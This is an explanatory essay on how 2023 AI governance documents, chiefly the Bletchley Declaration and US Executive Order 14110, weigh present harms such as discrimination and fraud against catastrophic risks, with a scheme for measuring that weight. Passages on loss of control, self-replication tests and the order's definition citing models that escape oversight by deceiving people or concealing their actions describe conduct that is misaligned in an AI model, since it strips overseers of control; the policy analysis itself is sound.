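# How government orders and international reports weigh present harms against catastrophic AI risks

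## The two kinds of AI risk and the documents that joined them

Public debate usually sorts the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) into two groups. Present harms are damage AI systems already do, such as discrimination, fraud, sexual deepfakes (fake explicit images of real people), privacy loss and worker surveillance. Catastrophic risks are possible AI-related events of very large scale, such as mass-casualty weapons, crippling cyberattacks or loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Researchers who studied present harms had quarrelled for years with those who studied catastrophic risks. In late 2023 governments and the United Nations issued joint documents, meaning single orders, reports or remits that deal with both kinds of risk. People still disagree about whether these documents help with both or only appear to.

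In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an August 2023 essay for *Time*, Brauner and Chan described two cases of present harm. Relying on risk profiles from AI systems, the Dutch Tax and Customs Administration wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and pushed them into poverty by demanding large repayments. A health system wanted an algorithm to allocate care by need, but the algorithm measured need by past spending on each patient. Because institutions had historically spent less on Black patients, the algorithm discriminated against them.

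The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of summaries from the chairs of that November's summit roundtables, gives two examples of catastrophic risk. The first is that a model could help a person with little expertise design a biological or chemical weapon. The roundtable on misuse concluded that the best models of the day, GPT-4 and its equivalents, made such attacks "slightly easier", and that the danger would grow. The second is loss of control. The roundtable on that subject judged the models of 2023 fairly easy to control, since they needed human prompting and usually failed at long plans, but it found too little evidence to rule out that a future system could threaten humanity's existence. Much of the dispute over present and catastrophic risks arises because present harms have victims who can testify and records that a court can examine, while the case for catastrophic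 risks rests largely on forecasts and on tests of what models can do.

### The distraction argument and the "address both" reply

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, asked AI laboratories in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May more than 100 AI professors, along with company executives and others, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

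Critics answered with the distraction argument, the claim that talk of AI catastrophe draws attention, money and law away from present harms. In *No need to wait for the future*, the Oxford professors Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) pointed out that experts had warned about AI's existing risks for many years. They asked readers to notice "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to "focus our attention on problems of today". In June, Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* described two ways this distraction might work. The picture of an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to own it, which attracts investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. It also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists lead the discussion of risk without other communities.

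The "address both" reply is that policy can pursue the two agendas together. Brauner and Chan, who had helped draft the extinction statement and collect its signatures, objected to a "false dichotomy between ongoing harms and emergent risks". They argued that the two share causes. Engineers do not know how to build systems that reliably behave as intended, which explains both the biased health algorithm and the fear of losing control of a stronger system. Competition and weak accountability also push organisations to deploy AI before they have checked it. They therefore proposed measures relevant to both kinds of risk, including independent audits, public oversight of computing power and data, and human review of critical decisions. They conceded that work on present harms "sometimes differs" from work on extinction.

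Some of this overlap had already appeared in *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*, a one-page brief from the Center for AI Safety in 2023. The Center, which is concerned mainly with large-scale risks, endorsed legal liability for AI developers and closer scrutiny of how they build their models. It took both proposals from the AI Now Institute, a research group whose director, Amba Kak, had criticised the industry leaders' letters in the *Nature* editorial.

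Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, were blunter, calling it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once. Both had led Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They added a rule from safety engineering that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone may ignore it. Their first point is a natural reply to *Nature*'s headline, but the distraction argument is harder to answer when it concerns things in short supply, such as ministers' time, research money, seats at a meeting and room in a bill. Two agendas can share root causes and still compete for all of these. The safety rule is a reason for a government to keep watching for a catastrophe, but it doesn't specify how much to take from other work to do so. In 2023 the critics mostly asserted that present harms were losing resources to catastrophic risks.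 To establish this, they would have needed to show that present harms received less than they would have otherwise.

### How both agendas entered the same texts

The British government initially planned a narrow agenda for the first global AI safety summit, which it hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the government's introduction for the public and participants, focused on two categories of risk: misuse, for example in biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control. It also confined the meeting largely to "frontier" AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose AI (AI that can do many kinds of task, like the models behind chatbots) that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of its time. It left misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation to existing international processes and each country's domestic policy.

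Using a different forum for each kind of risk was one way to address both, but more than 100 organisations and individual experts saw it as exclusion. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, coordinated their open letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak with two campaign groups and released it two days before the summit. The signatories called the event "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks. They wrote about people who lose a job because of an algorithm's decision, or whom a lender profiles unfairly by postcode. They too thought the agendas compatible, but they put present harms first because success there would "lay the foundations for managing future risks".

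In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary for the Washington research centre CSIS, Michael Frank wrote that arguably the greatest point of contention during and after the summit was whether a focus on frontier safety actively undermines work on bias and discrimination. Outsiders could not observe ministers' priorities directly, so both sides cited evidence from official documents, such as a published scope, a list of invited groups or a set of commitments.

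The main documents and bodies appeared within eight days:

- **26 October 2023:** UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI for 12 months. Its 39 members, from 33 countries, served in a personal capacity, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*.
- **30 October:** US President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told federal agencies how to promote AI and manage its risks.
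- **1 November:** 28 countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration.
- **2 November:** Britain, as the summit's host, announced that it had commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair a "State of the Science" report, which became the International AI Safety Report.

The sponsors of several of these documents presented them as answers to both concerns. Guterres recalled in *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board's Report 'a Crucial Milestone'* that AI already carried "immediate and long-term risks" when he launched the UN body. Biden (2023), in *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order*, moved within a few minutes from chemical, biological and nuclear dangers to scammers who clone a relative's voice, and then to biased software that decides who gets housing or a job. Two analysts at CEPA, a Washington policy institute, thought the 111-page order was an attempt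 to satisfy every camp, and they reported that critics worried it might not satisfy any of them.

In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) made the most explicit case for addressing both kinds of risk together. Speaking at the US embassy in London on the summit's opening day, she accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could endanger humanity. She then described a senior who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She proposed that AI safety should cover "the full spectrum of AI risk". A White House background note, archived by The American Presidency Project (2023), listed this wider definition among the speech's three goals.

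### The Bletchley Declaration

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, turns to present harms first, after an opening on AI's benefits. The countries observed that AI is already used in housing, employment, transport, education, health, accessibility and justice. In the third paragraph they recognised "significant risks" in those areas and listed what needs attention, including human rights, transparency, fairness, accountability, human oversight, bias mitigation and privacy. Most of these are values or remedies rather than specific harms. The word "discrimination" does not appear, and the text does not mention fraud, sexual deepfakes or the surveillance of workers. The closest it comes to deepfakes is "deceptive content", which the countries placed among "unforeseen risks" although people were already using AI to make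 it.

The countries turned to frontier AI in the fourth paragraph, where they named as sources of danger intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning systems that do not do what people want. They were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also wrote that frontier systems may amplify disinformation, so the paragraph does not fully separate the two kinds of risk. The wording is milder than in much of the surrounding debate, and the countries did not mention extinction, existential risk or weapons.

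| | Present harms | Frontier risks |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the text | Second and third paragraphs | From the fourth paragraph on |
| What the countries named | Areas of daily life, values and remedies, deceptive content | Misuse, control, cybersecurity, biotechnology, disinformation |
| Urgency | "critically important"; "necessity and urgency" | "especially urgent" |
| Next steps | Welcome for existing efforts; general cooperation on "the broad range of risks" | A two-part agenda, a research network, further summits |

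The last row matters most. For everyday harms, the countries welcomed work that others were already doing. For frontier risks, they resolved to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation and set an agenda of shared scientific understanding and risk-based national policies, including evaluation metrics and safety-testing tools. They also gave developers of frontier AI "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but wrote no matching sentence for the landlords, employers or hospitals that use AI on people. The Declaration's opening seems to give present harms priority, but its commitments seem to favour frontier risks. The final text largely kept Britain's original division of labour, under a wider preamble.

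Participants seem to have wanted more balance than that. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that work on frontier risks "is not mutually exclusive" with work on existing harms, and that participants wanted current risks tackled with "the same energy, cross-disciplinary expertise, and urgency". This is the "address both" reply in an official record, but it is the host's account of a discussion and does not bind any government.

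The science report grew out of the frontier half of the Declaration, in which the countries resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks. Britain then commissioned the report from Bengio. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the statement that announced the work, gave it a "narrowly defined scope" in research on frontier models. By the time of the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), 100 experts had contributed, and a panel representing 30 countries, the UN and the EU had advised them.

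### What force each kind of document has

An executive order is an instruction from the US president to the federal government. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* explains that a valid order has the force of law unless Congress, a court or a president undoes it. An order binds federal agencies, but it can reach private companies only where Congress has already given the president power over them. Biden therefore invoked the Defense Production Act, a statute for urgent national needs, to make companies report on their most powerful AI systems. He also said that "we still need Congress to act".

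A president can cancel a predecessor's executive order with a signature. In an example from the Congressional Research Service, President George H. W. Bush required a notice to federal contractors' employees about union membership, Bill Clinton revoked the requirement in 1993, George W. Bush restored it in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009. Executive Order 14110 lasted less than fifteen months. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, as he reported to Congress in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025).

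At the summit Britain launched an AI Safety Institute whose remit, in the UK government's summary, ran from "social harms including bias and misinformation" to loss of control. A remit like this sets out what staff may study but does not by itself give them power over anyone else, and a minister can change it without a vote in Parliament. The institute could test models before release because companies had agreed to let it. Fewer governments joined the plan for these tests than agreed the Declaration. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and a group of AI companies, but not China, which had agreed the Declaration.

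Expert reports are not binding. The UK government decided at the outset that Bengio's group would not make policy or regulatory recommendations, so its report can influence decisions only through officials who choose to use it. The UN advisory body could make recommendations, but it needed member states to act on them, and Guterres had to "call on Member States" to take them up. UN General Assembly resolutions are generally recommendations to governments, but the Assembly has authority over the UN's own bodies, so a resolution can create a panel, define its subject and require it to report. The Bletchley Declaration is weaker still, since it is a political statement with no treaty obligations and no body to enforce it.

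## How to measure the weight a document gives to each risk

A government can give weight to a risk at three levels: what a document says about the risk (the text), what it orders or empowers someone to do (the mandate), and what officials then do (implementation). A risk may rank high at one level and low at the next, so a reader should take the levels in order, calculate the same ratios for present harms and for catastrophic risks at each one, and keep the results separate.

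| Level | Measure | Ratio for one kind of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Share of words | Words about this risk ÷ words about either |
| Text | Order of mention | Passages that put this risk first ÷ passages that mention both |
| Text | Examples | Examples of this risk ÷ examples of either |
| Text | Firmness | Statements of this risk as fact ÷ all statements about it |
| Mandate | Number | Duties on this risk ÷ duties on either |
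| Mandate | Force | Binding duties on this risk ÷ all duties on it |
| Mandate | Deadline | Duties with a date ÷ all duties on this risk |
| Mandate | Legal power | Duties that cite a power over outsiders ÷ all duties on this risk |
| Mandate | Named official | Duties with one responsible official ÷ all duties on this risk |
| Mandate | Money | Sums set aside for this risk ÷ sums for either |
| Implementation | Completion | Due tasks verified as done ÷ all tasks due |
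| Implementation | Staff | Staff working on this risk ÷ staff on either |
| Implementation | Spending | Money spent on this risk ÷ money spent on either |
| Implementation | Survival | Duties in force under a new government ÷ duties in force before it |

A duty is a binding or advisory instruction to one person or body to produce one result. The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) is long enough to illustrate most of these ratios and how they can mislead.

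### The text

Counting words gives extra weight to any risk that a document addresses in detail. Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to propose identity checks on people who buy American cloud computing through foreign resellers, and the clause lists details as specific as credit card numbers and the time of each login. All those words would count towards security risks, although they describe a single duty.

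Which risks come first depends on the passage. The order's statement of purpose lists present harms (fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation) first and national security last. Its eight principles start with safety and security, including biotechnology and cybersecurity, while civil rights come fourth and consumer protection fifth.

A count of a document's examples should include only harms, not values or remedies. By that rule, the Bletchley Declaration contains almost no examples of present harm.

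Documents describe present harms more firmly because those harms have already happened. The administration wrote that AI systems "have reproduced and intensified existing inequities", but only that AI "could" increase the misuse of synthetic genetic material. A cautious verb may reflect limited evidence rather than low concern, so the firmness ratio is more useful for comparing successive editions of one report than for comparing two risks.

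### The mandate

Any count of duties depends on how the counter separates one duty from the next. *EO on AI*, a table of the order's tasks by the consumer group Public Citizen, puts the reporting rules for AI developers and those for owners of large computing clusters in one row, but another reader could fairly count two duties. Summaries also contain errors. The table gives the Treasury 180 days for a report on banks' cybersecurity, while the order gives it 150, so it is safer to code from the original.

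The order's verbs fall into roughly four grades of force:

- **"Shall require":** an official must make people outside government do something.
- **"Shall submit" or "shall issue":** an official must produce something, such as a report or guidance.
- **"Shall consider":** an official must think about something. In one clause on AI in the workplace, agency heads "shall consider" encouraging the adoption of best practices for employers.
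- **"Is encouraged to consider":** nobody has to do anything.

Only the first two grades deserve to count as binding, because an official can "consider" a measure and then drop it.

A document can have more clauses about one risk but more binding clauses about another. Suppose an order has ten clauses that encourage agencies to think about biased hiring software and one that requires companies to report dangerous biological tests. Present harms then have 91% of the clauses, but the only binding clause is about catastrophic risks. Scoring the clauses doesn't show which risk has more weight, because the result depends on the points chosen. If an advisory clause gets one point and a binding clause gets three, present harms lead by ten to three. Catastrophic risks lead only if a binding clause gets more than ten points, and the order gives no basis for choosing that number. It is better to report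 the number of advisory and binding clauses separately than to combine them into one score.

A soft verb can also reflect the limits of the president's authority. Biden's order defines "agency" to exclude independent regulatory agencies, which Congress set up to operate with some independence from the White House. In one sentence on tenant-screening software, the housing secretary "shall" issue guidance, while the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau "is encouraged to" do so. The order uses the same soft verb when it asks independent agencies to help assess risks to critical infrastructure, so the verb depends more on the addressee than on the risk. The wording is still softer for many consumer harms, because independent agencies police them, while the clauses on weapons and cyberattacks went mostly to departments that Biden could command.

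Money is often the hardest mandate measure to use. The order names up to $2 million in prize money for business accelerators that teach companies about AI, which has little to do with either kind of risk. The whole order is also "subject to the availability of appropriations", so it could give an official a duty without the money to carry it out. If a document sets aside nothing for either kind of risk, the money ratio is undefined, and a reader should record that rather than a zero.

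### Implementation

The completion ratio should count only tasks that were due by the date of the check. Someone who checked the order's progress after 200 days should have left out the 240-day tasks. Duties without a deadline never fall due, so the ratio excludes them no matter how little anyone does about them. For example, the attorney general had no deadline to "coordinate with and support" other agencies in enforcing civil rights law on AI discrimination. Outsiders can check much more in a document that sets many deadlines.

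Outsiders also need evidence that a task was done, and that evidence may not be public. The order required a report on AI and weapons for the president and a report on synthetic content for two White House offices, but the public could see them only if they were released. A coder therefore needs three possible answers for each task: done, not done and unknown. The Stanford University researchers who counted the order's duties also checked which ones agencies had verifiably carried out.

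Staff and spending can be hard to assign to one risk, because the same engineers may test a model both for bias and for its ability to help with pathogens. Unless an agency publishes how it divides their time, this staff and spending belongs in a shared category. Whether duties survive has to be recorded separately for each one, because a regulation or office that officials created under an order can continue after the order lapses, and a new president can revoke a duty that agencies have already completed.

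### Risks that fit both groups

One topic can include both present harms and catastrophic risks, so topic labels don't separate them. A cyberattack can stop work at one clinic for a day or shut down a country's power grid. In one sentence, Biden asked independent agencies to consider both fraud, which already has many victims, and "risks to financial stability". TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* described a survey in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 categories of AI risk to have more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes on current trends.

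The scale of damage a clause describes is a better guide. If a clause doesn't describe one, a reader can put it in a third group, "both", and calculate each ratio twice, adding that group first to present harms and then to catastrophic risks. If the ranking changes, the document doesn't support a firm answer.

Catastrophic risks need dividing too, because a single "catastrophic" column would hide differences in how a document treats misuse and loss of control. Using a model to design a bioweapon depends on the model following instructions, whereas loss of control begins when it doesn't follow them. A government can do a lot about one and little about the other. Biden's order has a subsection on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Evasion of human control appears as one of three examples in the definition of a "dual-use foundation model", the order's term for a large general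 model that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Self-replication appears in a list of test results that companies must report.

### Two clauses under misleading titles

Clause 4.5(a)(iv) concerns child sexual abuse material and intimate images of real people made without their consent. Both are present harms, but the clause is in the section titled "Safety and Security". The last sentence of 5.3(a), which concerns harm to consumers and workers, is under "Innovation and Competition". Public Citizen sorted its table by these section titles. Its short descriptions mention watermarking for the first clause and competition for the second, but neither mentions the victims. The table below compares the two clauses with 4.2(a), the order's reporting rule for powerful models.

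| | 4.2(a) | 4.5(a)(iv) | 5.3(a), last sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section title | Safety and Security | Safety and Security | Innovation and Competition |
| Kind of risk | Mainly catastrophic | Present | Present, and unfair competition |
| Verb | "shall require" | "shall submit" | "is encouraged to consider" |
| Deadline | 90 days | 240 days | None |
| Legal power | Defense Production Act | None cited | Federal Trade Commission Act, if the Commission chooses |
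| Who is responsible | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Commerce | Federal Trade Commission |
| Money named | None | None | None |
| Who outside government must act | AI developers and owners of large computing clusters | Nobody | Nobody |

Clause 4.5(a)(iv) is weaker than the verb "shall" makes it look. The Secretary of Commerce had to write one report on six subjects, including tools for preventing these images, so a reader could count the clause as one duty or as a sixth of one. Clause 4.5(b) adds a duty to develop guidance within 180 days of the report, with measures for all six subjects. But neither clause requires a company to stop its model from producing the images.

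Unlike 4.5(a)(iv), the sentence in 5.3(a) names a real power, the Federal Trade Commission's authority to make rules, but its verb is weaker. Biden only encouraged the Commission to consider "whether to exercise" that power, "as it deems appropriate". A coder who scored legal power without looking at the verb would rank this sentence too high.

Counting both clauses under present harms, rather than under the titles of their sections, adds one binding duty to write a report and one encouragement. This increases the number of duties on present harms more than their force.

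### What published coding schemes count

AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, is one of several large-scale efforts by research groups to code AI policy documents. It is a public collection of AI laws and policies run from Georgetown University. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, annotators apply 77 codes in five groups: risk factors, harms, governance strategies, incentives for compliance and areas of application. They consider only text that has practical effect, so AGORA is better for studying mandates than preambles.

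AGORA's categories separate a flaw in a system, such as bias, from the damage that follows, but they don't separate present damage from catastrophic damage. For example, the code for harm to physical health or safety covers death, injury and shortened life, so it would fit both a faulty medical device and a bioweapon. AGORA's entry for Biden's order, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, has tags for 9 risk factors and 22 governance strategies. Each tag shows only that a subject appears in the document, so a passing clause can get the same tag as a long set of rules.

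Even trained coders disagree about how to code a document. In *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, Arnold, Schiff and colleagues had two separate pairs of annotators code the same 21 documents. Their agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect, was 0.83 overall but 0.43 for the weakest code. If one person codes a document alone, a second reader will probably put some clauses in different categories.

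Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, came closer to measuring weight. They used 684 federal documents from AGORA, which a language model had scored for 24 risks as having no coverage, minimal coverage or good coverage. Good coverage typically means at least a paragraph of explicit measures. Breadth is the share of all documents that mention a risk, and depth is the share of those mentions that reach good coverage. Four of the 24 risks bear directly on the comparison between present and catastrophic risks:

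| Risk | Mentions | Breadth | Good coverage | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 87 | 12.7% | 37 | 42.5% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 23.4% | 62 | 38.8% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16.4% | 48 | 42.9% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 | 26.3% |

Discrimination and weapons received almost equal depth, fraud came up most often, and AI pursuing its own goals, the category nearest to loss of control, ranked lower on both depth and frequency. These figures don't suggest that catastrophic risks crowded present harms out of federal documents. But they are weak evidence of legal force, because the collection includes proposals and counts a bill that Congress never passed as much as a law. The scores also have a known bias. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, which uses the same kind of scoring,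 warns that the model tends to find coverage wherever a document uses governance language.

Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, sorted policies by aim: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. Twenty policies they chose as models of safety and security averaged 53.3 out of 100 on that aim and 54.7 on national security, which is another reason to distrust titles. The scores measure whether a subject is present, but don't distinguish a clause that restricts a practice from one that exempts it. Several of the experts they interviewed stressed funding and enforcement, and one suggested adding a line on enforcement to every scoring sheet.

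*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) records whether an instrument is a statute, an executive order, guidance or a policy paper, and whether the body behind it has formal enforcement powers. These entries describe the force of whole instruments and institutions, so measuring how much force a document gives to each risk still requires reading it clause by clause.

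### Cause, need and older law

A low count of duties in an AI document doesn't prove that protection is weak. The AGORA dataset leaves out general laws such as the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which already forbids much of the discrimination that an AI system might commit. Older laws often cover present harms, but few cover loss of control. New duties on catastrophic risks may therefore fill a gap, while a soft clause on discrimination may refer to a law that courts can already enforce with penalties.

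The ratios also can't show how much weight a risk deserves. An even split would be right only if the two kinds of risk needed equal effort. Hung and colleagues compared coverage with experts' ratings of how vulnerable each sector of the economy is, but warned that the two have no common unit and that extensive coverage doesn't guarantee effective governance.

According to the distraction argument, talk of catastrophic AI risk draws attention and resources away from present harms. A ratio from a single document can't test that causal claim. Without the talk of catastrophe, an agency that spends 30% of its AI budget on present harms might have spent 50%, or it might have had no AI budget at all. A test would need to compare the agency's spending before and after the document appeared with that of a similar agency or country that had no such document.

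## Executive Order 14110: what it said and what it ordered

Executive Order 14110 opens with AI's "promise and peril". It says irresponsible use could lead to fraud, biased or discriminatory systems, disinformation, workers losing jobs and influence, weaker competition and, last, dangers to national security. The opening doesn't explain the national security dangers, so someone who read only that far would think the order was mainly about present harms.

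The order then sets out eight principles that agencies must follow "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". The first is safety and security. The others cover innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and American leadership abroad. Four of the eight (workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy) mainly concern present harms, and only the first mainly concerns very large-scale dangers. The language on civil rights is the strongest. The administration says it "cannot—and will not—tolerate" AI that disadvantages people who already lack equal opportunity, and it promises "rigorous regulation".

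The order does not contain "existential", "extinction" or any word with the stem "catastroph", although two days later the United States agreed to the phrase "serious, even catastrophic, harm" in the Bletchley Declaration. The administration described similar dangers in national security terms, as weapons, cyberattacks and threats to critical infrastructure. Word searches can mislead about present harms too. "Disinformation" appears only in the opening list, and "fraud" appears three times, but only one of those three passages calls for action.

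Executive Order 14110 gives roughly equal space to catastrophic risks and present harms. Section 4, on safety and security, takes up about 25% of the order's characters, and sections 6 to 9, on workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy, together take up about 23%. Each section's share could be off by a percentage point, and section 4 includes some present harms, such as sexual deepfakes.

### Reporting on the most powerful models

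The most forceful provision in the order is the reporting rule in section 4.2, which applies to "dual-use foundation models". A model fits the Biden administration's definition if it meets five conditions:

- Its developer trained it on broad data.
- It generally learns by self-supervision, which means finding patterns in raw data without people labelling the answers.
- It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.
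- People can apply it in a wide range of contexts.
- It performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health and safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

The definition gives three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws across many targets, and escaping human control or oversight by deceiving people or concealing what the model is doing. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards to stop users from exploiting these abilities.

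Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from any company that was developing such a model or "demonstrating an intent" to. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act. Companies had to keep the government informed about three things:

1. **Training:** what they were training or planned to train, and how they protected the process from sophisticated attackers.
2. **Weights:** who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters, which someone could steal and use to run the model), and how the company protected them.
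3. **Tests:** how the model performed in red-teaming, in which testers try to find a system's flaws, and what the company had done to make it safer.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming. Until the guidelines were ready, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four subjects: helping non-state groups get biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

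A company can't be sure what a model will be able to do until after training and testing, but it can estimate in advance how much computation the training will take. Biden told the Secretary to define technical conditions for reporting and supplied temporary ones. These covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetic steps). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The conditions also covered any computing cluster that was housed in one data centre, had network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second.

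A cluster running at that speed would reach the general threshold in 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days, and the biological threshold in about 17 minutes. Real training takes longer because clusters don't run at their theoretical maximum. The order set no deadline for the Secretary to replace these temporary figures.

The rule required companies to make disclosures, but they did not need a licence to train or release a model, and no official gained the power to stop them. Before NIST finished its guidelines, a company that had not run any tests had no results to report.

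Biden also gave the Secretary 90 days to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their computers to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. His authority came from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and a national emergency over cyberattacks declared in 2015. This duty was weaker than the reporting rule in one respect, because a proposed regulation binds nobody until the government makes it final.

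### Weapons, synthetic DNA and infrastructure

Section 4.4 covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, especially biological weapons. The Secretary of Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to create these threats. The Secretary's report to the president had to identify which types of model presented a risk and recommend rules for training, releasing and using them. The Secretary of Defense had 120 days to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. That study had to consider whether training AI on government pathogen data could be dangerous. Under section 4.1, the Secretary of Energy had 270 days to develop tools for testing whether models produce outputs that could contribute to nuclear, chemical or biological threats.

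The most detailed part of section 4.4 concerns companies that make DNA and other nucleic acids to order. A customer could use such a company to obtain the genes of a dangerous pathogen, and the administration thought AI could substantially increase this risk. Screening means checking both the sequence a customer orders and the customer. The order set out four steps:

1. Within 180 days, the White House science office would publish a screening framework, with criteria for identifying dangerous sequences and methods for checking customers.
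2. In the same period, NIST would start working with the industry on technical standards.
3. Within 180 days of the framework's publication, every agency that funds life-sciences research would require the researchers it funds to buy from suppliers that follow the framework.
4. In those same 180 days, the Department of Homeland Security would develop a way to stress-test the screening, and it would then report on the results every year.

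The framework would only "encourage" suppliers to screen. The third step put pressure on them, because a supplier that refused would lose customers with federal grants. A supplier whose customers had no federal money could still ignore the framework.

For critical infrastructure, such as power grids, agencies had 90 days to assess how AI might make each sector more vulnerable to failures and attacks, and they had to repeat the assessment at least once a year. The Department of Homeland Security then had to add NIST's advice on AI risk to the safety guidelines for owners and operators. After that, two senior White House officials had 240 days to coordinate steps towards making all or part of those guidelines mandatory, which could eventually have led to binding safety rules for private operators.

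The order paid much less attention to loss of control than to misuse, and its provisions on catastrophic risks mostly concerned weapons and cyberattacks. Its only specific provisions on loss of control were the definition and the self-replication tests. It did not commission a study of the risk, set up a framework for it or make any official responsible for it.

### Workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy

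Section 6 required two reports on employment within 180 days. The Council of Economic Advisers was to report on AI's effects on the labour market, and the Secretary of Labor on how well programmes such as unemployment insurance could support people who lost their jobs to AI. The Secretary also had 180 days to publish voluntary best practices for employers on job losses, pay, health and safety, and the data they collect about staff. With no deadline, the Secretary also had to issue guidance reminding employers who monitor staff with AI that the law already required them to pay for all hours worked.

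Section 7, on civil rights, has three main parts, the first of which covers criminal justice. It gave the attorney general a year to report on the use of AI in sentencing, parole, bail, police surveillance, crime forecasting, prisons and forensic work, and to recommend safeguards and limits on these uses. The heads of the federal civil rights offices also had to meet within 90 days to discuss how to use their powers against algorithmic discrimination.

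The second part concerns public benefits, which states and cities often run with automated systems. The Secretary of Health and Human Services had 180 days to publish a plan for those systems, meant to promote notice to recipients, regular checks for unjust denials, and appeals to a human reviewer. The Secretary of Agriculture had to issue similar guidance for that department's benefit programmes. These measures address the kind of failure behind the Dutch fraud accusations, but the order called only for a plan and guidance and gave recipients no new rights.

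The third part covers hiring, housing and credit. The order gave the Secretary of Labor a year to publish guidance for federal contractors on avoiding discrimination when they use AI in hiring. For lending, Biden encouraged two independent financial regulators to consider requiring companies to check for bias in their underwriting models, which help decide who gets a loan.

At the start of Section 8, on consumers, Biden similarly encouraged independent agencies to consider using their full powers against fraud, discrimination and threats to privacy. No other operative clause mentions fraud, the first harm in the order's opening list. Later in the section he encouraged the Federal Communications Commission to consider action on AI-assisted robocalls.

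The duties on healthcare were firmer. The Secretary of Health and Human Services had 90 days to create a task force, which then had a year to write a strategy that included monitoring how well AI tools work for different groups of patients. The Secretary also had a year to start a safety programme with voluntary patient-safety organisations to set out a common way to identify clinical errors caused by AI, including those due to bias, and specify a central system for tracking them. The order also required guidance and an "AI toolkit" for schools within a year.

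Section 9, on privacy, mostly covers research and the government's own conduct. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, had to examine the personal data that agencies buy from brokers, except for national security uses. NIST had a year to write guidelines on differential privacy, a mathematical method for sharing facts about a group while limiting what anyone can learn about any one person in it. None of these duties limited what data companies could collect.

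Sections 6 to 9 required cabinet secretaries to write reports, plans and guidance. The clauses about using legal powers over companies were requests to independent regulators, and no clause in these sections ordered an official to impose a new duty on private companies. The order also stated that it created no right that anyone could enforce in court against the government, so someone wrongly rejected by an automated benefits system could not sue an agency for ignoring the order.

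### The government's own use of AI

The strongest rules on present harms are in section 10. Biden gave OMB 150 days to issue guidance that would include "required minimum risk-management practices" for government uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. Where appropriate, agencies would have to:

- consult the public and assess the quality of the data
- look for algorithmic discrimination and reduce it
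- tell people when they are using AI
- keep monitoring the system after they deploy it
- offer human review and a remedy to people whom a decision harms

Each agency would also appoint a Chief AI Officer with primary responsibility for managing these risks, and would have to report publicly on its compliance. A department that used AI to process benefit claims could fall under these rules, but a private landlord using tenant-screening software would not.

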